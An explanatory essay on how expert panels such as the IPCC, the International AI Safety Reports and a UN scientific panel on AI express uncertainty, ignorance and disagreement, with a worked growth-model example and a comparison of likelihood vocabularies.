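# Representing deep uncertainty and ignorance in consensus assessments of AI

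## What a consensus assessment is and what it can be uncertain about

A consensus assessment is a report in which an appointed panel of experts jointly judges the evidence on a question for the people who must make decisions about it. The best-known ones come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose methods other panels have widely copied. Panels have also assessed the ozone layer, the loss of species and the effects of shale gas drilling. AI has had assessments since 2025, with the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 and a preliminary report in July 2026 from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

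Each of these panels has to tell its readers how sure it is. If the members agree on how a process works and lack only the exact figures, a range of figures is enough. But they often disagree about how the process works, especially on AI, and a single range can then hide the disagreement.

### How an assessment differs from a review or a forecast

A literature review usually has a few authors, who choose the question themselves and write for colleagues, while an assessment normally starts with a request from someone who has the power to act. In its guide for authors, IPBES (2018), the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, rules out new primary research. Its experts review and synthesise existing findings, sometimes re-analyse old data, and then add their own judgement. A reviewer can leave out that judgement and report only that five studies found an effect and three found none, but the panel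 has to tell a minister what to conclude from all eight.

Forecasters give a number for a specified event, and anyone can check it against the outcome once the date has passed. Assessment panels make some forecasts too, but much of an assessment concerns causes, the effects of possible remedies, or gaps in knowledge, and no later event will show whether the panel described the evidence fairly. In *Scientific assessments*, Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt (2017) drew on their work on shale gas in South Africa and saw much of an assessment's value in separating what experts know and agree on from what they partly know and from what remains speculative or contested. Public argument can then concentrate on the contested matters, which often involve values as much as facts. According to a manual for assessment practitioners from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in the 1990s clarity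 about what scientists did not know about the climate guided policy as much as clarity about what they agreed on.

Farrell, Jäger and VanDeveer, in *Overview*, use the word "assessment" for the whole social process by which people organise and present expert knowledge, including the printed report. The process affects the findings. Scholes and colleagues say that discussion in a well-run assessment usually brings opinions closer together, because extreme positions turn out to have no evidence behind them. This is a merit when the evidence is good, but when the evidence fits two accounts equally well, agreement may depend more on who took part. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly volume on the IPCC, calls this "judgement uncertainty" and notes that the IPCC generally does not assess it.

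### Why governments commission them

An assessment that nobody asked for tends to go unread. More than 1,500 scientists contributed to the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, but they worked largely apart from the national governments they were writing for, which mostly ignored the report even though it was technically good. By contrast, Scholes and colleagues credit the Ozone Assessment of 1985 with preparing the way for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. UNEP attributes the difference largely to ownership, since decision-makers heed a report they regard as their own.

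The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*, the Reagan administration and some other governments also feared strong policy statements from independent scientists, and wanted a body run by representatives whom each government would appoint. The political scientist Peter Haas, as reported by Hannah Hughes, considers the panel an attempt by governments to gain control over the scientists.

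The IPCC's rules fit both motives. The principles the IPCC (1998) adopted, and has since amended several times, call for policy-neutral reports and for review by both governments and experts. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, and argue over degrees of certainty as they do so. At the 2021 session, for example, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "unequivocally".

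People in other fields have called for their own IPCC, for instance on antibiotic resistance. Pearce and Mahony (2023) warn that copying the model can go wrong if people don't look closely at the IPCC's role in climate science and politics.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Most later distinctions between risk and uncertainty derive from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances. They may calculate the distribution, as with a fair die, or estimate it from experience, as insurers do with house fires. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share does, so the loss becomes a cost like wages. Knight reserved "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count.

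He conceded that people in such a situation still express their opinion as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feel towards it as they would towards any other probability. This matters to readers of an assessment because they cannot tell from the figure alone whether "70 percent" reflects a count of similar cases or somebody's opinion.

Later writers use "uncertainty" more broadly, for anything short of complete knowledge, and ask where the gap in our understanding lies. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) does this for the models that analysts use to advise on policy, where a model can be as simple as a diagram of what causes what.

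**Parameter uncertainty** means not knowing the values of the quantities in a model whose form everyone accepts. Someone baking in a new oven knows that heat cooks the bread but not how far the oven runs above its dial, which they will learn after baking a few loaves.

**Structural uncertainty** means not knowing which model of causes and relations describes a process. For example, a houseplant's leaves turn yellow, and its owner cannot tell whether it has had too much water or too little. Counting the yellow leaves every day will not help, but looking at the roots might. The two explanations call for opposite treatments, and both may be wrong, since the plant could have a pest. Walker and colleagues likewise allow that several models may be plausible or that none may be adequate.

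**Deep uncertainty** is a wider condition. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) says it exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that relates the driving forces to each other, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. A couple choosing a town to live in for the next forty years may face it if they disagree about what makes a town prosper, neither can estimate the odds that a given town will, and one wants quiet while the other wants work. Walker and colleagues did not set out to cover disagreement about values, because they looked at uncertainty from the modeller's side and left the valuing of outcomes to the policymaker.

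Walker and colleagues think statistics can sometimes handle structural uncertainty, provided that someone can describe statistically how far the model is likely to be from the truth. For example, if two gardeners agree that overwatering is three times as likely as drought, they have an ordinary probability. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel are stricter, counting model structure among the uncertainties that cannot be treated with probabilities. The stricter view seems safer for a new technology, for Knight's reason that there are few earlier cases from which to learn how often each sort of model has turned out right.

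**Ignorance** means not knowing enough even to list the possible outcomes or the processes that produce them. A traveller who realises she knows too little about a country to decide what to pack has recognised her ignorance. If she assumes the country is just like home, her ignorance is unrecognised, and it doesn't occur to her to ask what to pack. Walker and colleagues call the unrecognised extreme "total ignorance" and point out that nobody can know its full extent. A panel can therefore report only recognised ignorance, which can be graded in several ways.

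Writers on the subject don't all use these words in the same way. *Quality in environmental science for policy* describes the existing classifications as incompatible with one another and criticizes most of them for focusing on what analysts can quantify, which makes knowledge look more precise than it is.

### Two curves through the same data

Suppose a new messaging service opens with 1,000 users and has 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 over the next four years. Each count has a random error of about 5 percent. An analyst who assumes that users multiply by the same factor each year has to estimate that factor and the starting number. With the usual statistical fit, the 95 percent confidence interval for the factor is 1.94 to 2.06, which implies between 210,000 and 310,000 users in year 8. This is parameter uncertainty, because the analyst has assumed the form of the curve and is uncertain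 only about the starting number and growth factor.

Two of her colleagues reject the assumption. One expects the service to run out of people to sign up, so that growth slows as the number of users nears a ceiling of one million. The other thinks that users attract users, so that growth speeds up as the service gets bigger. Let x be the number of users in thousands, t the time in years, and r the growth rate while the service is still tiny, here about 0.69 a year, which is a doubling. The two models then differ by one sign:

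- Levelling off: dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/1000), which gives x = 1000·2^t / (999 + 2^t).
- Feeding on itself: dx/dt = r·x·(1 + x/1000), which gives x = 1000·2^t / (1001 − 2^t).

| Year | Steady doubling | Levelling off | Feeding on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 68 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 344 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 1,047 |
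| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | no finite value |

*Users in thousands.*

Up to year 4, both rival formulas stay within 2 percent of the counts, well inside the error. By year 8, one reaches 204,000 and the other 344,000, both outside the first analyst's band. Just before year 10, the self-feeding formula goes to infinity. No real service can do that, so something must stop the growth earlier, but the model doesn't include what would stop it or when.

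Now the analyst gets four independent counts for each of the same years instead of one. Her error halves, and her band for year 8 shrinks to between 233,000 and 282,000. She has less parameter uncertainty and looks better informed. But the two rival models fit the new counts about as well as they fitted the old ones, and their values for year 8 now lie further outside her band.

In principle, enough counting would tell them apart. But if each colleague may adjust the starting number and the growth rate to fit the data, their curves differ over those early years by at most about half a percent, and detecting that would take more than a hundred independent counts a year. This assumes purely random errors, and a counting method that drifted by one percent could spoil the test. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, cite the statistician J. C. Bailar, who found that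 random variation tended to be small beside the other uncertainties in the large policy problems he had seen, from unemployment figures to the ozone layer. Walker and colleagues give the general rule that anyone who attends only to statistical uncertainty is assuming that the form of the model is about right.

Evidence of another kind would help more. If the decision can wait, the colleagues could wait until year 8. They could also study the mechanism by asking new users why they joined or finding out how many people might ever want the service. Such work may also add to the uncertainty. For example, a survey might show that users leave in groups when their friends leave, which would introduce a third model to consider. Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge about a complex process can reveal uncertainties that nobody had noticed.

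Real panels face the same difficulty. The IPCC's 2007 report left the rapid flow of polar ice out of its assessment and noted the omission. *Uncertainty* describes a serious conflict behind that omission, and adds that levees built for the middle of the projected range of sea levels are very different from levees built for its upper end. A reader who looked only at the range would not have learned that it left out a process. The dispute over whether AI progress will level off or AI will speed up its own development closely resembles the two curves.

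Under the IPCC's principles, members are expected to do their best to reach consensus and, where they cannot, to represent differing scientific views in the document. The principles don't specify how to present those views when members hold different models. A panel on the messaging service could print the first analyst's band. It could average the two rival models and announce 274,000 users, a figure neither model's author believes. It could print both curves, with or without odds, or it could write that nobody knows.

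## How current AI assessments state uncertainty

The AI assessments of 2025 and 2026 mostly take the last two of these approaches. They describe rival views in words, usually without probabilities, and list what nobody yet knows. What a reader can infer from such a description depends partly on who wrote it and what they agreed to by signing it.

### Who writes and reviews the reports

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, was presented as the work of 96 experts. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The second edition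 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, narrowed the scope to risks that arise with the most capable systems, because the evidence there is thinnest.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations commented on a full draft. The writers used the comments where they saw fit. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose own products the edition assesses.

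The writers also had full discretion over the text, so no government delegate could hold up a sentence over one word, as delegates do at the IPCC. This may weaken governments' sense of ownership, which UNEP thinks largely decides whether they heed an assessment. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries.

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI by resolution in 2025, with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists and to exclude military uses. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) came out in July.

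The two bodies overlap. Besides Bengio, the UN panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to both safety reports, and the panel repeatedly cites the 2026 safety report, including for its account of the difficulty policymakers face. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent assessments.

### What "consensus" commits members to

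The United Nations panel describes its findings as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". The consensus thus applies to the report as a whole. The findings do not record who dissented, so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members accept a particular sentence or only 25.

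In the 2025 safety report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text need not represent the views of any individual who worked on it, and in the second the Chair takes ultimate responsibility. The belief the contributors say they share is that scientific discussion of AI is necessary, which doesn't commit them to any view about AI itself.

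People who disagree about whether AI could escape human control cannot sign a joint estimate of how likely that is, but they can confirm that the text describes each side fairly. This may be the most that such a group can honestly offer. Readers get a well-reviewed account of the dispute but still have to decide what to make of it.

### What the words tell a reader

The United Nations report gives no fixed meaning to any word for certainty. The safety reports' opening pages explain the reports' scope, sources and procedures, but do not give a probability for "likely" or "plausible".

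The 2025 edition lists signs of a high-quality source, such as authors who describe their methods, admit limitations and discuss objections in good faith. These criteria help decide which studies are included, but individual findings carry no indication of how well their supporting studies met them. In the 2026 reference list, an asterisk marks work published by an AI company or written by mostly company-affiliated authors. The asterisk indicates a possible conflict of interest but doesn't grade the work.

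The table takes seven wordings from the second edition, roughly from the firmest to the loosest.

| Subject | Wording | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other abuse using AI-made content | "well-documented", but systematic data "remains limited" | It happens | How common it is |
| Today's systems escaping control | They "lack the capabilities" | The writers saw no such danger from the systems of late 2025 | How long this will hold |
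| Work | AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" | The writers expect it | How probable it is, when it will happen, or whether jobs will disappear |
| Biological weapons | Developers "could not exclude" that models might help novices | Testing did not settle the matter | How probable such help is |
| Cyberattacks | Whether attackers or defenders gain more "remains uncertain" | The writers take no side | Whether the two sides gain equally |
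| Progress to 2030 | It is "plausible" that it slows, continues or accelerates | The writers rule out none of these | Which is most probable |
| Future loss of control | Expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly" | There is a real dispute | How many experts hold each view |

*Wordings from Bengio and colleagues.*

Even the firmest of these needs careful interpretation. In recorded cases, executives have transferred millions to impostors, and the number of AI-content incidents in the OECD's monitoring database has risen sharply since 2021. But the rise could come from more fraud or more reporting, and Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassed victims often stay silent, so the count could be misleading in either direction.

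A precise figure from one study can also look firmer than the judgement printed near it. On biological weapons, the same writers cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. They call the evidence that AI gives people real help with such weapons "mixed", because earlier trials found little or no effect and a recent one, which carries the asterisk, found a substantial one. A minister who remembers only the 94 percent could mistake a result about troubleshooting for an answer to that broader question.

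Saying that experts disagree is more informative when the reasons are included. Bengio reported in 2025 that some experts thought losing control of AI within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. "Some" could mean three people or half the field. A year later, Bengio and colleagues explained that experts disagree because they have different views about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them. This is structural uncertainty, because the disagreements are about the process itself. Readers who know the reasons can work out which new evidence should change which experts' views.

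The United Nations panel does something similar in a footnote on economic forecasts. In the survey it cites, experts who assumed the same speed of AI progress still disagreed widely about the effects, so most of the disagreement was about how labour markets absorb AI. This finding is more useful to a labour ministry than the range of forecasts alone, which spans an order of magnitude.

When terms for uncertainty have no fixed meanings, a document can state the same claim with different levels of confidence. The UN panel writes in its main findings that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by AI-generated deepfakes. Fifteen pages later, in a box on the same subject, it writes that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases while others contest it, and that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern". Someone who reads only the first passage will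 be more certain than the panel seems to be.

The meaning of "reliably" shifts in a similar way in the 2026 safety report. The report states in its list of key developments that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks, apparently based on a success rate of 80 percent. A later chapter states that 80 percent probably falls short of what many professions would require before letting a system work alone.

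### Evidence gaps and the evidence dilemma

The 2026 safety report has passages headed "Evidence gaps" throughout its chapters on capabilities and risks, and the United Nations panel gives seven examples of areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These are the plainest statements of ignorance in the two reports, and they list very different gaps together.

Some of these gaps are in measurement. Nobody has a standard way to record the energy, water and minerals that AI uses from mining to disposal, and a government could pay someone to develop one. Others are in understanding how a process works. The UN panel says that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on a whole society, such as a loss of shared facts. More data on individuals may not help much with this second kind of gap, just as more counts did not help the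 analyst of the messaging service.

In other cases, evidence may exist or could be gathered, but few people can see it. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological weapons risk breaking national security laws or a weapons treaty, so most use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. States classify relevant data, and companies withhold some results. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. In such a field, a lack of published evidence of harm is only weak evidence that the harm isn't real.

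All three reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice that these gaps force on governments. Bengio et al. describe it in the 2025 edition as a trade-off between acting early, with measures that may prove ineffective or unnecessary, and waiting for firm evidence, which may leave society exposed to a risk that arrives suddenly. Their example is AI-assisted cheating in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The UN panel's summary emphasizes that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide, though the panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

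The phrase "evidence dilemma" describes a problem of timing and does not indicate how strong the evidence is for any particular risk. Fraud with cloned voices has already produced victims, so a government can act on it without much of a dilemma. For loss of control, the decisive evidence might be the disaster itself. To use the idea, a minister would need to know roughly how long the missing evidence will take to arrive and how much harm waiting would do, and general statements of the dilemma give neither. The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes a partial solution that some companies and governments are developing, in which they agree in advance which new evidence will trigger which measures.

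### How findings age

The 2025 edition covered evidence published before 5 December 2024, so its findings did not reflect the test results for o3 that OpenAI released before the report came out in January. Bengio added a Chair's note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained abilities since the experts assessed the risks, and footnotes to several findings refer to the note.

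The second edition covers evidence from before December 2025. In its chapter on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write, "For now, reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible." They base this on software tasks. The best agents succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person just over two hours, and 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take about 25 minutes.

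The same writers report that the length of task agents can manage had been doubling about every seven months. If L₀ is the length now and d the doubling time in months, the length after t months is

L = L₀ · 2^(t/d).

If L₀ is a little over two hours and d is seven months, task length reaches about seven hours after a year, close to a working day. In July the United Nations panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, and a doubling time of four months would give about seventeen hours. By December 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A reader of the report could therefore have estimated when its sentence would stop being a good guide to software work, although "reliable" is open to interpretation because the sentence gives no success rate.

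Other stated limits became outdated just as quickly. A chart in the second edition lists things that most experts agree AI cannot do, including carrying out projects of several days independently and solving mathematical or scientific problems that need novel insight. By July the UN panel was reporting that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months.

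Some findings lasted much better, including those about recorded frauds. The statement that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI also held despite a great deal of news. The UN panel reports that in spring 2026 an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel still concluded that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders.

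How long a finding stays accurate depends on its subject. Statements about what AI cannot do go out of date quickly, and they nearly always underrate later systems. When the UN panel cites older tests of AI on AI research, it adds that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" because systems have improved since, so readers know to adjust them upward.

The panels know that their findings date quickly. Bengio and colleagues call existing reviews, including their own, "static snapshots", and the UN panel promises updates through the year and short briefs on particular subjects. But old editions stay in circulation after new ones appear. The introduction to the 2026 report gives the closing date for evidence, which an official who copies the sentence about long tasks into a briefing will probably leave out. Its "for now" will then seem to refer to the day it is read. Putting a date beside each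 finding about capabilities, and the doubling time where the writers know it, would keep that information with the quotation.

### Whether a fixed vocabulary would help

The IPCC uses calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each word for a degree of certainty has a published definition. An AI panel could do the same. The most practical benefit would be consistency. If the UN panel's members had had to choose a defined term in both of their passages on elections, they would probably have noticed the mismatch. With a published definition, readers would also know whether the "likely" in the sentence about automating work means slightly better than even or nearly certain.

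A word such as "likely" can only express a probability that somebody holds, however, and it is unclear whose probability it would be. UN panel members need not endorse each point, so "likely", even with a defined meaning, might represent the view of all of them or of a bare majority. The panel could solve this by saying how many members accept the term, but this would show its divisions to governments that may look for an excuse to wait.

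Likelihood terms are harder to apply to loss of control. If some experts find it implausible and others likely, a term for a middling probability would match nobody's opinion, and a range wide enough to include everyone's would be almost uninformative. A panel could keep its defined terms for narrower claims on which members do agree, for example that the systems of a given month cannot copy themselves to new computers without help, and describe the wider dispute and the reasons for it. Readers might then take the absence of a term as a sign that the risk is small, so the panel would have to explain each time that it left the term out because the experts could not agree.

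Statements that use defined terms for uncertainty go out of date as quickly as those that use vague ones. If the 2026 report had called it "very unlikely" that agents could finish a day's programming, and attached a probability, the sentence would have looked more exact but gone out of date just as soon.

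## Likelihood scales: words tied to probabilities

The best-known fixed vocabulary for likelihood is the IPCC's. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven main terms, each with a range of probabilities. American intelligence analysts also have a seven-term scale. It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

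| IPCC term | Probability | Nearest US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

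IPCC authors may also write "extremely likely" (95–100 percent), "more likely than not" (above 50 percent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 percent).

The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" covers probabilities from 66 to 100 percent, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain". An author who writes "likely" claims only that the probability is at least about two thirds. In everyday speech, though, when a surgeon says an operation will likely succeed, the patient assumes the surgeon would have said "very likely" if the odds were that good.

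Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give probabilities as numbers, such as 90–95 percent, when they have enough information. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they simply lack knowledge. A probability of 50 percent is justified for a coin toss but not for a question that nobody can answer. An AI panel that could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI would break this rule if it called the two outcomes about equally likely.

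### Kent's odds and the American standard

The American scale goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951. That March, US intelligence officials reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, whose estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had all approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed. Members of an AI panel could likewise agree to call an outcome "plausible" while having very different probabilities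 in mind.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, collected eleven phrases and tried to assign odds to each, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that no reader would notice them. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels: almost certain (93 percent, give or take 6), probable (75, give or take 12), chances about even (50, give or take 10), probably not (30, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7, give or take 5).

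Kent's table leaves out "possible". He wanted to reserve the word, unmodified, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to plan for them anyway. He warned that readers would stop noticing it if writers also used it for trivial matters. The statement in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate works much like Kent's "possible", although "plausibly" alone doesn't show whether the writers had no odds in mind or could not agree on any.

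Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the numbers gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed usage and found that people broadly agreed on "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed about much of the rest. According to a later CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976 but later dropped the experiment.

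ODNI now requires analysts to use its terms when they state a likelihood. It also forbids them to put a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which grades how well the evidence supports a judgement. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, senior officials had complained that the combination confused them, and analysts still disagreed about the difference between likelihood and confidence after the rule took effect. The IPCC lets its authors combine the two.

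The American and IPCC scales can give the same probability different names. An outcome with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An AI panel would probably have readers from both fields, so it could not assume they knew which scale it had adopted.

The American ranges don't overlap, which also makes the forecasts easier to check afterwards. Suppose a panel calls a hundred outcomes "likely" and 95 of them happen. On the American scale the panel was too cautious, since only 55 to 80 should have happened. On the IPCC's scale 95 is consistent with "likely", so nobody would learn that the panel habitually understated its case.

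### How readers understand the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether members of the public read the IPCC's likelihood terms as the IPCC defines them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) describes their survey, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the authors meant, with a lower and an upper bound.

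The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, with its table of definitions. The other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The results table shows the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range.

| Term | With a separate table of definitions | With the range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
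| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

*Figures from Budescu.*

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended, so readers thought the scientists were much less sure than they were. Most put "very likely" at around 70 percent, according to Fordham Now, the university's news site. The separate table helped little. Readers who had it placed "likely" within its intended range 38 percent of the time, compared with the 34 percent expected from picking numbers between 0 and 100 at random.

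For the two extreme terms, printing the range in the sentence roughly doubled the share of readers' estimates that fell within it. Over all four terms, the share rose from 27 to 40 percent, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, so six in ten estimates were still outside a range the reader had just seen. One of the researchers thinks people's own opinions affect how they read the terms, and if so, no format will remove all of the error. People with strong opinions about AI may well read an AI panel's terms in the same way.

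*Lost in translation?* compares how British and Chinese readers interpret the IPCC's likelihood phrases. The Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were much further from the official ones. A panel also can't count on specialists to know the definitions. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022) surveyed experts from several disciplines, and their interpretations only partly matched the IPCC's guidance.

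Budescu recommends that the IPCC print the probability range every time it uses a likelihood term, let authors narrow the range when they know more, and stop the ranges from overlapping. He would also move the boundaries to fit ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from what American respondents meant by the words in daily life and tested them on the Australian and British answers. About 40 percent of those answers fell within the new ranges, against 26 percent for the IPCC's. The improvement is about as large as the one from printing the range, but "very likely" would no longer mean 90 percent or more, so its definition would differ between old and new reports.

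The IPCC's authors disagreed about the findings. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quote one who thought the panel should consider the study carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change, because policymakers at a recent launch had understood the terms and not seriously objected. Budescu's figures suggest people can easily think they understand such terms when they don't.

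### Where the probability comes from

An author needs a probability before choosing a likelihood term. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept probabilities based on observational statistics, model results, or expert judgement, and they normally expect high confidence in the underlying finding. Where scientists know little about the process that determines a quantity, authors should describe the evidence and the extent of agreement instead of assigning a probability.

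The probabilities behind one word may be of different kinds. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, gives the example of estimates of how much warming humans caused. For 2010–2019, one Bayesian study put it at 0.89 to 1.17°C. The researchers started from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value seemed beforehand, and updated it on the data. 90 percent of the resulting probability lay in that range. Another study gave a classical confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.30°C, from a method whose intervals would contain the true value 90 percent of the time in the long run. A reader can't simply take that 90 percent as the probability that the true value lies in this particular interval.

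The IPCC combined these with a third study and gave the label "likely" to the smallest range that covered all three after rounding, 0.8 to 1.3°C. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is best understood as a score for how well the evidence fits a claim, judged by whichever method the IPCC authors think best. Dethier also warns against using these scores directly in a calculation of expected costs and benefits.

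An AI panel could also obtain probabilities in several ways. To forecast the length of software task that agents will manage in a year's time, it could extend the measured trend and estimate the uncertainty from the scatter of past results. It would have to ask its members for the probability that people will lose control of an AI system, because it has no record of past cases to calculate it from. A short note after each term, such as "from trend data" or "judgement of the panel", would show readers which kind of evidence the term was based on.

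### When the models themselves are in doubt

For the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, climate scientists ran a set of models on a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising, and each model gave one figure for the warming by the end of this century. The IPCC fitted a bell curve to these figures. The middle 90 percent of the curve ran from 2.6 to 4.8°C above the late twentieth century, which would make the range "very likely" on the IPCC's scale, but the IPCC called it only "likely" because it did not fully trust the models.

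Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, explain why. The models share faults because their builders face the same limits on computing power, choose from the same few shortcuts for processes too small to simulate, and adjust their models to the twentieth-century climate. Models that agree may therefore all be wrong in the same direction. The report's lower term came out of informal discussion during writing and revision.

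If the models were right, the chance of an outcome outside the range would be 10 percent, but under "likely" it can be as high as 34 percent. The term doesn't specify how the additional probability, up to 24 points, is divided between outcomes below and above the range, which matters to anyone preparing for heat. In the models, warming has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 4.8°C. That chance rises to as much as 17 percent if the additional probability is split evenly, and to as much as 29 percent if it all lies above the range.

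Dethier suggests that authors should lower the likelihood if they are reasonably sure that the missing uncertainties would weaken support for the finding. If they cannot tell which way the uncertainties would push the result, they should leave the likelihood as it is and lower the confidence grade.

The IPCC's method makes sense for models that are variations on the same physics, but it can also be tried on models that differ in kind, such as those for the messaging service. The first analyst, who assumed steady doubling, had a 95 percent band for the number of users. Suppose she follows the IPCC and calls that band only "likely", with a probability of 66 percent, the lowest the term covers. In a bell curve, 95 percent of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle and 66 percent within 0.95, so her standard deviation must grow by a factor of 1.96/0.95, or about 2.05.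 She fitted her curve to the logarithm of the number of users, so she applies the factor on that scale to get a new 95 percent band.

| Year | Original band | Widened band | Levelling off | Feeding on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 210–310 | 170–380 | 204 | 344 |
| 9 | 410–640 | 325–805 | 339 | 1,047 |
| 10 | 800–1,320 | 610–1,720 | 506 | no finite value |

*Users in thousands.*

The widened band includes both of her colleagues' forecasts in year 8, only one in year 9, and neither in year 10. She could widen it further, but no factor would be right for long, because the forecasts move apart much faster than her band grows. Even in year 8 the band is misleading, because it treats 256,000 users as the most probable outcome, and neither colleague expects that number.

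The same thing would happen with AI. If forecasters agree that task length will keep doubling and disagree only on whether each doubling takes four months or seven, a panel can widen its range to cover both. But if some expect progress to level off and others expect AI to speed up its own development, a wider range is safe only for the near future, while the rival models still produce similar forecasts. The panel could state the date up to which it trusts the range, and describe the models separately after that.

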